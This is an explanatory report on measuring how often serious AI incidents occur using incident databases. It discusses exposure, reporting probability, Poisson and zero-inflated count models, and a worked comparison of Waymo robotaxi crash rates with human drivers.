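# Estimating how often serious AI incidents happen from incident databases

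## Incident counts, incident rates and the databases behind them

An AI incident database records events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm or came close to it. People use these databases to estimate how often serious AI incidents happen and whether the problem is getting worse. Regulators need this information to decide where to intervene, and insurers need it to set prices. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) reports that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have instead asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims.

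The usual measure of how often AI incidents happen is a yearly count. According to the consultancy RockCyber, Stanford University's annual AI Index report gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Both figures come from the AI Incident Database (AIID), the best-known public collection of incidents. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) plots the same series from 2012 to 2024, and notes that media reports probably miss many incidents and that the figures for past years keep changing.

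A 55% rise in one year may be bad news, but we cannot tell from the count alone. Santoro points out that reported harms could double because systems fail more often, because reporting or detection has improved, or because twice as many systems are in use.

### From events to records

Here, an event is an incident that happened, whether or not anyone recorded it, and a record is an entry in a database. A serious incident is an event whose harm exceeds a stated threshold. Laws and databases set that threshold differently, so the word "serious" means little unless the threshold is given.

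Events and records do not match one to one. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among users in the United States. For 2024 they found two records, each of a single suicide. For 2025 they found 12 records, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Almost all of these conversations come from two composite entries, one of which is based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The number of records therefore rose sixfold while the estimated number of events rose at least five-thousandfold, and most of that larger increase is an artifact of how editors grouped the news.

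Three quantities decide how many records a database gains in a year. Exposure (E) is the amount of opportunity for an event, such as miles driven or conversations held. The rate (λ, the Greek letter lambda) is the expected number of events per unit of exposure; a "base rate" is this rate over a stated period and population. The reporting probability (p) is the chance that an event becomes a record. Multiplied together, they give the number of records to expect:

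expected records = exposure × rate × reporting probability = E × λ × p

"Expected" here means the average over many imagined repetitions of the same year. The formula also assumes that each event produces at most one record, so an analyst has to merge duplicates before using it. Mengesha and colleagues name the same three factors, as does *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has some of the same authors.

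Take an invented fleet of driverless cars. In its first year it drives 10 million miles, has 2 serious crashes per million miles, and 40% of those crashes reach a database. The expected number of records is 10 × 2 × 0.4 = 8. The next year the database gains 16. At least four histories fit:

| | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Reporting probability | Expected crashes | Expected records |
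|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 20 | 8 |
| More driving | 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 40 | 16 |
| More danger | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 40 | 16 |
| More reporting | 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 20 | 16 |
| Much more driving, safer cars | 40 | 1 | 0.4 | 40 | 16 |

In the bottom row, the records doubled even though the cars became twice as safe per mile. Mileage figures would help distinguish some of these cases, but not all. Dividing records by miles gives 0.8 per million in the first year, 0.8 again if the fleet only drove more, and 0.4 if it also became safer. But it gives 1.6 for both "more danger" and "more reporting", so it can't distinguish them. Dividing records by exposure gives the incident rate multiplied by the probability that an incident is reported, and separating the two requires information from outside the database.

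Mengesha and colleagues break the path from event to record into six filters, and the reporting probability p is the product of the probabilities of passing each one. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause, make a record that survives, and pass that record to somebody who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fall within its scope. If each filter let through 80% of cases, only 26% of events would end up as records. A fatal robotaxi collision that a regulator investigates passes nearly every filter, whereas a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never produce a record. A single value of p for a whole database averages over very different kinds of incident, so it can change when the mix of incidents changes, even if reporting habits stay the same.

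### Chance variation and the Poisson distribution

Even with exposure, rate and reporting all fixed, the count will differ from year to year by luck. The standard description of that luck is the Poisson distribution. It applies when there are very many opportunities for an event and each carries a tiny chance of one, independently of the rest. Ten million miles of driving, any one of which could end in a crash, come close to this. If the expected count is μ (mu), the probability of seeing exactly k is

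P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). If events follow a Poisson distribution with mean E × λ, and each becomes a record independently with probability p, then the records follow one too, with mean μ = E × λ × p.

The distribution has a single parameter, μ, which is both its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The typical scatter is the square root of μ. For the fleet's first year, with μ = 8, the scatter is about 2.8 records in either direction. The formula gives roughly one chance in nine of 12 records or more, and one in ten of 4 or fewer. A 50% rise or fall is therefore not unusual, even in a fleet where nothing has changed.

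Large counts vary less in proportion to their size. A Poisson count with a mean of 233 has a standard deviation of about 15, so the AIID's rise from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025 is far too big to be Poisson variation alone. Exposure, the incident rate, reporting or some mixture of these changed between the two years.

An analyst can also check whether counts fit a Poisson distribution by comparing their mean and variance, which should be about equal. Real counts often vary more than the distribution allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. This can happen because μ itself changes, or because events or records arrive in clumps. In incident databases, an obvious source of clumps is the working habits of the people who add the records.

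### Databases filled from the news and from public posts

The AIID is a news-sourced database built from press coverage and public submissions, which nobody has a duty to file. By the middle of 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Mengesha and colleagues learned from correspondence between the contributors and the database that most contributors read about an incident and then sent in the article. Human editors decide what becomes an incident. The database is meant to make repeat incidents less likely, and its threshold for inclusion is low. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives a working definition of an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. No injury is needed, so Uber's self-driving cars running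 red lights qualified.

Mengesha and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. The highest incident number on the database's home page had reached 1,697 by September 2026, but the true total may be a little lower because these numbers are IDs rather than a count.

How fast that number grows depends a good deal on the editors. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new incident numbers for May to July 2026, compared with the 108 Atherton had reported for the three months to January. The later batch includes a large group from Kosovo. Atherton, who edits the database, had searched local coverage there after reports of manipulated media around an election, then worked backwards in time. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred, and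 the warning deserves weight because Atherton's own searches produced them. In the formula, such a search raises p for one country without changing λ.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, built the second large news-sourced collection to inform policy. The process is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident must have led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. Neither definition sets a minimum severity.

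In mid-2026 Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, 14,530 in all. At the start of December 2026 the monitor showed about 19,533. That total should be quoted with care, because some entries are doubtful or seem to overlap. Among the entries dated 1 December 2026 is a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit, which the software labelled a hazard. Another entry combines a test on a simulated network in Britain with real attacks on the Canadian government, and a separate entry from the same day covers what appear to be the same Canadian attacks. The method is known to split one event into several entries. Articles join an existing entry for only four days after the event, so a lawsuit or an inquest months later will probably create a new one.

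The OECD also notes on its page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This ratio corrects for growing interest in stories about AI, but it is no substitute for an incident rate, because the number of news events about AI does not measure how much people use it. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) only tracks how the share of coverage shifts among 14 themes.

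A third source, the Loss of Control Observatory, collects posts on the social network X. Users have no duty to post and no common threshold for what is worth posting. A case can enter the database only if a user notices it and chooses to post about it publicly, so the AI product's popularity and its users' habits both affect the count.

### Databases filled under a legal duty

Agencies keep administrative databases of mandatory reports for enforcement or oversight. Two good examples cover driverless cars, which is why so much of the evidence on AI incident rates comes from these cars.

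The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes since 2021. The requirement covers crashes involving automated driving systems, which aim to do all of the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human stays responsible. The system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety described the requirement as the only national one of its kind in its comments to the agency (IIHS (2026)). NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency wants early notice of possible safety defects so that it can investigate and, if necessary, take vehicles off the road.

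NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) gives the crash-reporting thresholds in force. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed away. Less serious crashes of these systems go into a monthly report if the property damage will probably exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle hit another vehicle. Companies must report alleged crashes even if they have not confirmed them. NHTSA publishes the reports each month with personal details and confidential business information removed, and in mid-2026 the files ran to 15 May.

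*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes of automated driving systems in these files between July 2021 and June 2025. Crashes involving light vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 295 in 2023 and 495 in 2024, and there were 434 in the first half of 2025. The fleet also changed. Vehicles with no safety driver on board made up 5% of the crashes in late 2021 and 89% in early 2025. Many of the recorded collisions are weak evidence of how well the software drives, because the automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged.

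The federal data cannot show whether crashes are rising faster or slower than driving, because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Santoro describes driverless cars as the one field where the missing denominator is largely not a problem, and cites NHTSA's reporting rules among the reasons. That is too generous to the federal data. NHTSA calls its reporting order an early-warning mechanism, and wrote in an older summary that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric".

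Mandatory reporting does not raise p to one either. A manufacturer whose Level 2 cars send back little data may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. A rival with better telemetry learns of more crashes and so reports more, even if its cars are equally safe.

California collects the missing mileage data for its own roads. According to Abraham and colleagues, every company that tests autonomous vehicles there must report collisions within ten days and its total autonomous miles once a year, or face penalties. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The AIID accepts entries from the whole world, but it gained at most four driverless-car incidents in any month of that period. Because companies must report both collisions and miles, the Californian data come closer than any other AI incident source to supporting an ordinary incident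 rate.

### Which reporting duties are in force

Laws that cover AI more generally have begun to require incident reports, but they will not soon produce public data. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those in critical infrastructure, to be reported to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Only the duty on general-purpose models has much practical effect yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). Articles written before the amendment, including Santoro's, give August 2026 as the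 starting date.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already applies, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Both bind only a handful of developers of the most advanced models and cover only very serious incidents: catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with an AI-specific reporting duty as of May 2026, not counting rules for single sectors such as NHTSA's.

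None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive. European reports go to separate offices with no mandate to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. So for the next year or two, outside analysts who want a rate for anything other than cars will work mainly from news coverage.

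### Why wildfire statistics

Wildfire researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, counting how many fires start in each cell of a region per day or month. Most cells have none on most days, while a few have several. The underlying rate also changes with the season, weather, land use and climate, so a model that assumes a constant rate fails quickly. AI incident series look much the same. In the AIID's driverless-car records from July 2014 to February 2025, Abraham and colleagues counted 75 incidents in 128 months, and 57% of the months had none. The count models that fire researchers use extend the Poisson distribution to handle empty cells, clusters and changing rates, and their mathematics isn't specific to fire. The comparison is weaker for reporting, because a large fire is visible from the ground and from space and leaves a measurable burn scar, whereas a chatbot conversation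 that ends badly may leave no trace visible outside the company.

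## Defining the incident and measuring exposure

To calculate a rate, an analyst needs a count of one kind of event in one population over one period. Incident databases rarely contain such a count, because their editors and regulators collect records for other purposes. The analyst must therefore decide what counts as one incident, how severe it has to be, who or what was at risk, and which dates to cover. The analyst should make these decisions before counting, since a definition chosen afterwards can easily be biased towards the answer somebody wanted.

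Mengesha and colleagues offer a template called SORT, modelled on the questions doctors use to frame a search of the medical evidence. SORT stands for subject (who or what is at risk), opportunity (what exposes the subject to harm), risk event (the harm to count) and timeframe. Their chatbot question concerns conversations in which US users seek support from conversational AI systems over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The quantity to estimate is the number of these conversations per calendar year in which the system encourages the user or fails to discourage them. Because the subject is a conversation rather than a person, one user can count many times.

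The database entries are awkward to use for a question this exact, because a single entry can cover one case or many. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model pick out the matching entries in the AIID, estimate how many harms each one covered, and add them up. This gave a count of 2 from 2 entries for 2024, and at least 10,014 from 12 entries for 2025. Six of those 12 were individual cases, three were safety tests in which researchers had drawn out harmful replies, and three summarised many cases. The safety tests arguably don't belong, because a tester is not a user seeking support.

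In the OECD's monitor, the same question matched 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed summaries and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Both databases therefore show a threefold rise in individual cases. Composite entries are better treated as evidence of scale than counted as events.

People can still disagree about which incidents fit a written definition. When people judged whether a sample of entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) matched two such definitions, their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.56 for injuries from autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

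### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups news reports under the incident they describe. In March 2025, it held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). The number of reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58, so counting reports instead of incidents would mostly measure press interest.

Deciding where one incident ends is harder. A crash happens at a specific time, but Paeth and colleagues describe harms that last for an unclear length of time or come as a series of events that editors cannot neatly separate. For example, editors could count a disinformation campaign with forty fake videos as one incident or as forty.

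*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts a harmful event or ongoing episode as one incident, together with any lawsuits and investigations that follow. It pools the AIID, the OECD's monitor and a third public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, and arrives at 9,001 incidents since 2016. The OECD's monitor contributed 6,129 of these, a third fewer than the 9,218 incidents it had listed a few months earlier. Most of the missing entries described no actual harm or duplicated others. Under this rule, a campaign that runs for two years and harms thousands of people counts once, so a rate based on it measures how often episodes occur rather than how many people they harm.

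Analysts also need a rule for dating incidents, because the choice of date can change the year in which an incident is counted. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date under which a database listed it, the listed date was a median of 117 days later. In a quarter of cases, it was more than 485 days later. The start date was available for fewer than half of the 9,001 incidents.

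A collision between two cars can be counted as one crash or as two crashed vehicles, as Waymo, the robotaxi company, explains on its safety data page. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's figures count its own vehicles, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

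### From 1,692 crash reports to 64 crashes

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to make all of these choices in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of how often driverless cars crash per mile compared with human drivers. They started from the reports that companies filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024.

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
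| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with automation engaged | 736 |
| Possibly reportable to police | 159 |
| Of these, Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Of these, with no human driver | 64 |

Removing duplicates reduces the count the most. Companies file updates as they learn more, and several companies often had to report the same crash. General Motors, which owned the robotaxi company Cruise, filed a second report on every Cruise incident. Waymo's contractor for test drivers did the same for supervised Waymo cars. NHTSA supplies an identifier that links reports of the same incident, but warns that it may be missing or wrong when other fields are missing or wrong. Teoh and colleagues call merging the reports slow and prone to error, and acknowledge that they may not always have kept the best record.

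They then read the narratives and excluded 239 of the 977 incidents. A human was driving manually in 107, 88 happened off public roads in places such as parking garages and hotel driveways, and 76 were not really crashes, as when a parking gate's arm came down on a car. Some incidents fit more than one category. They excluded incidents on private property because police crash data usually leave them out. They kept crashes in which a safety driver took over just before impact to avoid a collision. They also removed two incidents whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

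Severity was the next problem, because companies had to report almost any physical contact, whereas people report far less. More than half of all US crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a famous name. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. A complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene usually did not. Towing alone was weak evidence, because a light knock can disable a sensor and leave the car unable to drive. At least two of the three authors had to agree on how to classify a crash, and all three discussed any case without that agreement.

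Of the 736 crashes, they judged 80 reportable, 79 "maybe" and 577 not reportable. To be cautious, they counted the maybes as reportable, which gives 159 crashes, or 22%.

The authors say the subjectivity of this step may be the study's main limitation. Companies had redacted something in nearly every narrative, and IIHS told NHTSA that "minor damage" sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes a broken rear windshield. As a check, the authors looked at how often the reports mentioned police involvement. They found it in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the possibly reportable ones and 68% of the reportable ones. This ordering is reassuring. The authors also take these figures as a sign that they overestimated how many crashes would reach the police, but this is less convincing, because the percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes, more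 than the 159 they counted. However, police may be more likely to come when a robotaxi is involved.

Different definitions have produced very different totals from the same federal files. For 2024, Mengesha and colleagues count 537 incidents, while Teoh and colleagues count 362 public-road crashes with automation engaged, 61 of them possibly reportable.

### From a count to a rate

The numerator and the denominator have to describe the same driving. Waymo was the only company to publish usable mileage, and only for cars without a human driver. Teoh and colleagues took the figures from the company's own study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They therefore had to leave out 70 possibly reportable crashes by other companies and 25 by supervised Waymo cars. The remaining 64 crashes happened over 49.96 million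 miles:

64 / 49.96 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

An exact Poisson interval measures how much this figure could vary by chance. Its lower end, 49.3, is the expected count at which 64 or more crashes would have a 2.5% probability. Its upper end, 81.7, is the expected count at which 64 or fewer would have a 2.5% probability. Dividing both by the mileage gives a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles.

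That interval doesn't account for uncertainty in how the crashes were coded. Of the 64 crashes, 25 were clear cases and 39 were uncertain. The clear cases alone give a rate of 0.5 per million miles, well outside the interval, so the coding decisions affect the estimate more than chance does.

### The comparison with human drivers

For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas and years. They left out interstates and freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet operate.

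| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

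The overall ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Austin's result is based on two crashes, too few to support a conclusion. Counts that small need the methods described later.

The mix of cities doesn't distort the total much, even though Waymo did over half its driving in Phoenix, where the human crash rate is highest. At each city's human rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

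The result in Waymo's favour depends on using a comparable severity threshold, but not on how the unclear cases are classified. Before the police-reportability test is applied, driverless Waymo cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% higher than the human rate of 4.06. If only the 25 crashes that clearly meet the test are counted, Waymo's rate is 88% lower than the human rate.

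The choice of human drivers for comparison is another weak point. In San Francisco, the federal data cover an urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly within the city itself. IIHS puts the human injury-crash rate there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times as high. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes, which raises its figure by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest presumably comes from geography, since Waymo uses only the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach fits its cars' driving more closely, but it depends on more modelling by a company with a stake in the result. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 76% lower than the human rate by IIHS's figures and 90% lower by Waymo's.

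Injury rates also depend on how many people are in the vehicles. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles that crashed, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. That benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving. The findings apply only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that the other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often their vehicles crash per mile.

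### Exposure as an offset

Dividing by miles works for a single rate. To compare several groups or periods at once, analysts usually fit a count regression, which models the logarithm of the expected count. Exposure enters this model as an offset: its logarithm, with the coefficient fixed at one. For the comparison above, the model is

log(expected crashes) = log(million miles) + a + b × driverless

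where "driverless" is 1 for Waymo and 0 for human drivers. The value of a is log(4.06), or 1.40, and b is log(1.28/4.06), or −1.15. Raising e to the power of b gives back the rate ratio of 0.32.

Fixing the coefficient at one means that doubling the miles driven doubles the expected crashes, other things being equal. If the coefficient were 0.8, doubling the miles would raise expected crashes by only 74%. An analyst can estimate the coefficient from the data, but the model then no longer describes a simple rate per mile.

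Errors in exposure do the most harm when they change over time. Because the model uses the logarithm of exposure, a constant percentage error affects only the constant a. If the true mileage is always 10% above the recorded figure, for example, the estimated rate is wrong but its trend is right. An error that changes over time looks exactly like a change in risk. Recorded human mileage in Phoenix fell from 24.3 billion in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024 while crashes hardly changed, so the human crash rate appeared to rise by 22%. In San Francisco, recorded mileage rose by 29% and the rate fell by a quarter. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, and found that it made little difference to their overall result, though it would have been a serious problem in a study of trends.

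### Choosing a denominator

A good denominator for an incident rate counts opportunities for the harm in question. Miles driven work reasonably well for crashes, although a mile on a quiet street carries less risk than a mile through a busy junction. For most other AI harms, the numbers that are easiest to find don't measure opportunities for harm.

The total number of users is a poor denominator when only a few users are at risk. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Dividing self-harm incidents by all users would make the risk look nearly 700 times smaller than it is for that group. The rate would also fall whenever the product gained users outside that group, even if the risk within it stayed the same.

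Mengesha and colleagues instead applied the 0.15% to their estimates of weekly US users across all chatbots, and got roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that 2.4 million of these were harmful in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%, and they conclude that chatbots became safer per conversation. However, they calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies that OpenAI had reported for its models in difficult self-harm conversations. The falling rate comes mostly from OpenAI's evaluation of its own models, which they applied to every other company's chatbot, so it provides no independent evidence from incidents.

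Counts of companies or agencies are flawed in a different way, because they miss growth in how much each one uses AI. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That number can hardly rise, but the number of hiring decisions that AI influences could grow tenfold without anyone outside the companies noticing. Similarly, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of US jurisdictions with police facial recognition grew only from 25% to 27% between 2023 and 2024, yet police searches on one commercial system reportedly doubled. Searches would be the better denominator for wrongful arrests, because those arrests result from searches.

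Dividing an incident count by a measure of exposure barely changes the trend if exposure stays flat. About 249 million American adults use the internet, and that number has barely changed since 2023, so the rate of deepfake investment scams per user rises about as fast as the count. The number of scam attempts would be a far more useful denominator, but nobody records it.

For healthcare, Santoro lists three possible units of exposure: every output of an AI model, every clinical decision that follows an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. If one hospital stay in 1,000 ends in harm and each stay generates 200 outputs, the rate is one harm per 1,000 stays or one per 200,000 outputs. Decisions seem the best unit because they are the point at which AI can change a patient's care, but most electronic health records don't log them. Where no direct measure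 of exposure exists, analysts use proxies, such as the GitHub stars that programmers give to software projects.

### Missing mileage

Even for driverless cars, an outsider calculating an industry-wide rate has to estimate the miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues divided NHTSA's 537 incidents in 2024 by about 57 million miles, and its 1,021 in 2025 by about 187 million. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. Both rates are far above IIHS's 1.28 because they include minor contacts.

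The 2025 mileage is uncertain because Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's total using the average of two estimates of its market share, its 49% share of the miles in an industry estimate and its 68% share of crash reports. The second estimate assumes that every company crashes equally often per mile, which is one of the things crash rates are used to test. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 with the 49% share alone and about 7.5 with the 68% share. Both are below the 2024 figure, but part of the drop may be due to the higher reporting threshold that took effect in June 2025.

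Companies hold the actual mileage figures, as NHTSA noted when it first released the crash data. In April 2026, IIHS asked the agency to require monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined the following month, in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It argued that an early-warning system is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies, and that adding mileage would change the system's focus and increase the burden on companies. The agency can still request the figures during an investigation. The argument about burden is not very strong, because California already collects yearly mileage from companies that test there.

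### The cost of a higher severity threshold

Serious events are harder to miss or hide, so raising the severity threshold usually makes the records more complete, but it also leaves fewer of them. The table applies successively stricter thresholds to Teoh and colleagues' data on driverless Waymo cars. All the thresholds cover the same 50 million miles, and the intervals are exact Poisson intervals.

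| Threshold | Crashes | Rate per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash on a public road | 372 | 7.4 | 6.7 to 8.2 |
| Possibly reportable to police | 64 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.64 |
| Possibly reportable, with a known injury | 14 | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.47 |
| Possibly reportable, with a serious injury | 2 | 0.04 | 0.005 to 0.14 |

The top of the interval is about 1.2 times the bottom in the first row and about 30 times the bottom in the last. The last row's two crashes are therefore too few to detect even a doubling of the risk.

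The best threshold depends on the comparison. A comparison of two periods for the same fleet under the same reporting rules can count minor crashes, which are plentiful. A comparison with human drivers needs a higher threshold, because people leave many minor crashes unreported. Injury or airbag deployment is a reasonable compromise, since both are fairly easy to identify in either set of records.

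More exposure makes an estimated rate more precise, but slowly when events are rare. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its published rates imply about 180 crashes with any reported injury, about 80 in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and about 3 with a serious injury or death. At that rate, the fleet would need to drive nearly 6 billion miles to have 64 crashes with a serious injury or death.

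## The count models used for wildfires

The simplest model for monthly fire counts is a Poisson regression like the one for Waymo and human drivers above, with land area in place of miles:

log(μ) = log(area) + a + b × temperature + c × humidity

Here μ is the expected number of fires in one month in one cell, such as a province or a square on a map. The variance is also μ, and the probability of no fires is e^(−μ), so a cell with two expected fires has a 14% chance of having none that month.

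Fire counts vary far more than a Poisson distribution predicts. *Zero-inflated negative binomial mixed models for predicting number of wildfires* (Bugallo, Esteban and colleagues, 2024) analyses 216,538 fires in Spain's 50 provinces from 2002 to 2015, an average of 25.8 per province per month. A Poisson distribution with that mean would almost never produce a month without a fire, but 951 of the 8,400 province-months had none. The seasons explain part of the gap, since a province had 54 fires in an average August and 6.1 in an average December. But the December counts don't fit a single Poisson distribution either. A distribution with their mean predicts fewer than two zeros among the 700 December counts, but there were 243.

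Adding weather and location to the regression accounts for some of this variation. To handle the rest, researchers add parameters to the Poisson model.

### Unmeasured differences: the negative binomial model

Two cells with the same weather can differ in ways that nobody measured, such as the number of campers or the state of the power lines. The negative binomial model represents these differences with a random factor G, which multiplies the expected count μ and takes a new value in each cell and month. For a given G, the count follows a Poisson distribution with mean μG. The factor G follows a gamma distribution, a distribution for positive numbers, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/r.

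The mean count is still μ, because G averages 1. The variance now has two parts. Poisson luck contributes μ, and the spread in the underlying rate contributes μ² times the variance of G:

variance = μ + μ²/r

Averaging e^(−μG) over all the values of G gives the probability of a zero:

P(0) = (r / (r + μ))^r

A small r means large unmeasured differences between cells. As r grows, G stays closer to 1 and the model approaches an ordinary Poisson. With μ = 2 and r = 0.5, the variance is 10 and 45% of cells have no fire, whereas a Poisson model with the same mean has a variance of 2 and 14% of cells with no fire.

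A large number of zeros doesn't need a special explanation. A negative binomial distribution with the Spanish mean of 25.8 and an r of about 0.57 predicts no fires in 11% of province-months, which matches the records. Statisticians call zeros excess only when there are more of them than the fitted distribution predicts, so counts with excess zeros under a Poisson model can have none under a negative binomial.

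### Certain zeros: zero-inflated models

Some cells can't have a wildfire at all in a given month, because everything is soaked or because there is nothing to burn. A zero-inflated model adds a probability π (pi) that a cell is in this state and its count is certain to be zero. Otherwise the count follows a Poisson or negative binomial distribution, which can also produce a zero by luck. For the zero-inflated Poisson model,

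mean = (1 − π)μ

variance = (1 − π)μ(1 + πμ)

P(0) = π + (1 − π)e^(−μ)

Of 1,000 cell-months with π = 0.6 and μ = 1.5, an average of 600 are too wet to burn. The other 400 have 1.5 fires each on average, but about 400 × e^(−1.5) = 89 of them have none by chance. That makes 689 zeros and 600 fires. The number of fires per cell-month has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1.14. The table compares this distribution with a Poisson that has the same mean, and with a negative binomial that has the same mean and variance (r = 0.67).

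| Fires in the month | Zero-inflated Poisson | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 689 | 549 | 652 |
| 1 | 134 | 329 | 206 |
| 2 | 100 | 99 | 81 |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 34 |
| 4 or more | 26 | 3 | 27 |

The Poisson model predicts far too few zeros and far too few busy months. The negative binomial comes much closer, although it has no certain zeros. Over 128 months, the length of the AI Incident Database's driverless-car series, the two would differ by about five zeros, which is within ordinary chance variation. Telling them apart takes a lot of data, and the next section covers the tests.

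An analyst sees only the counts, not which cells were too wet, so the model has to infer π from the months that had fires. In the example, 311 months had fires, with an average of 1.93 each. A Poisson distribution has that average among its non-zero counts only if its overall mean is 1.5, in which case it would produce 89 zeros alongside the 311 non-zero counts. The data contain 689 zeros, so the model counts the other 600 as certain zeros. This inference depends on fires in burnable months following a Poisson distribution. If they vary more than that, the model will count some ordinary quiet months as certain zeros.

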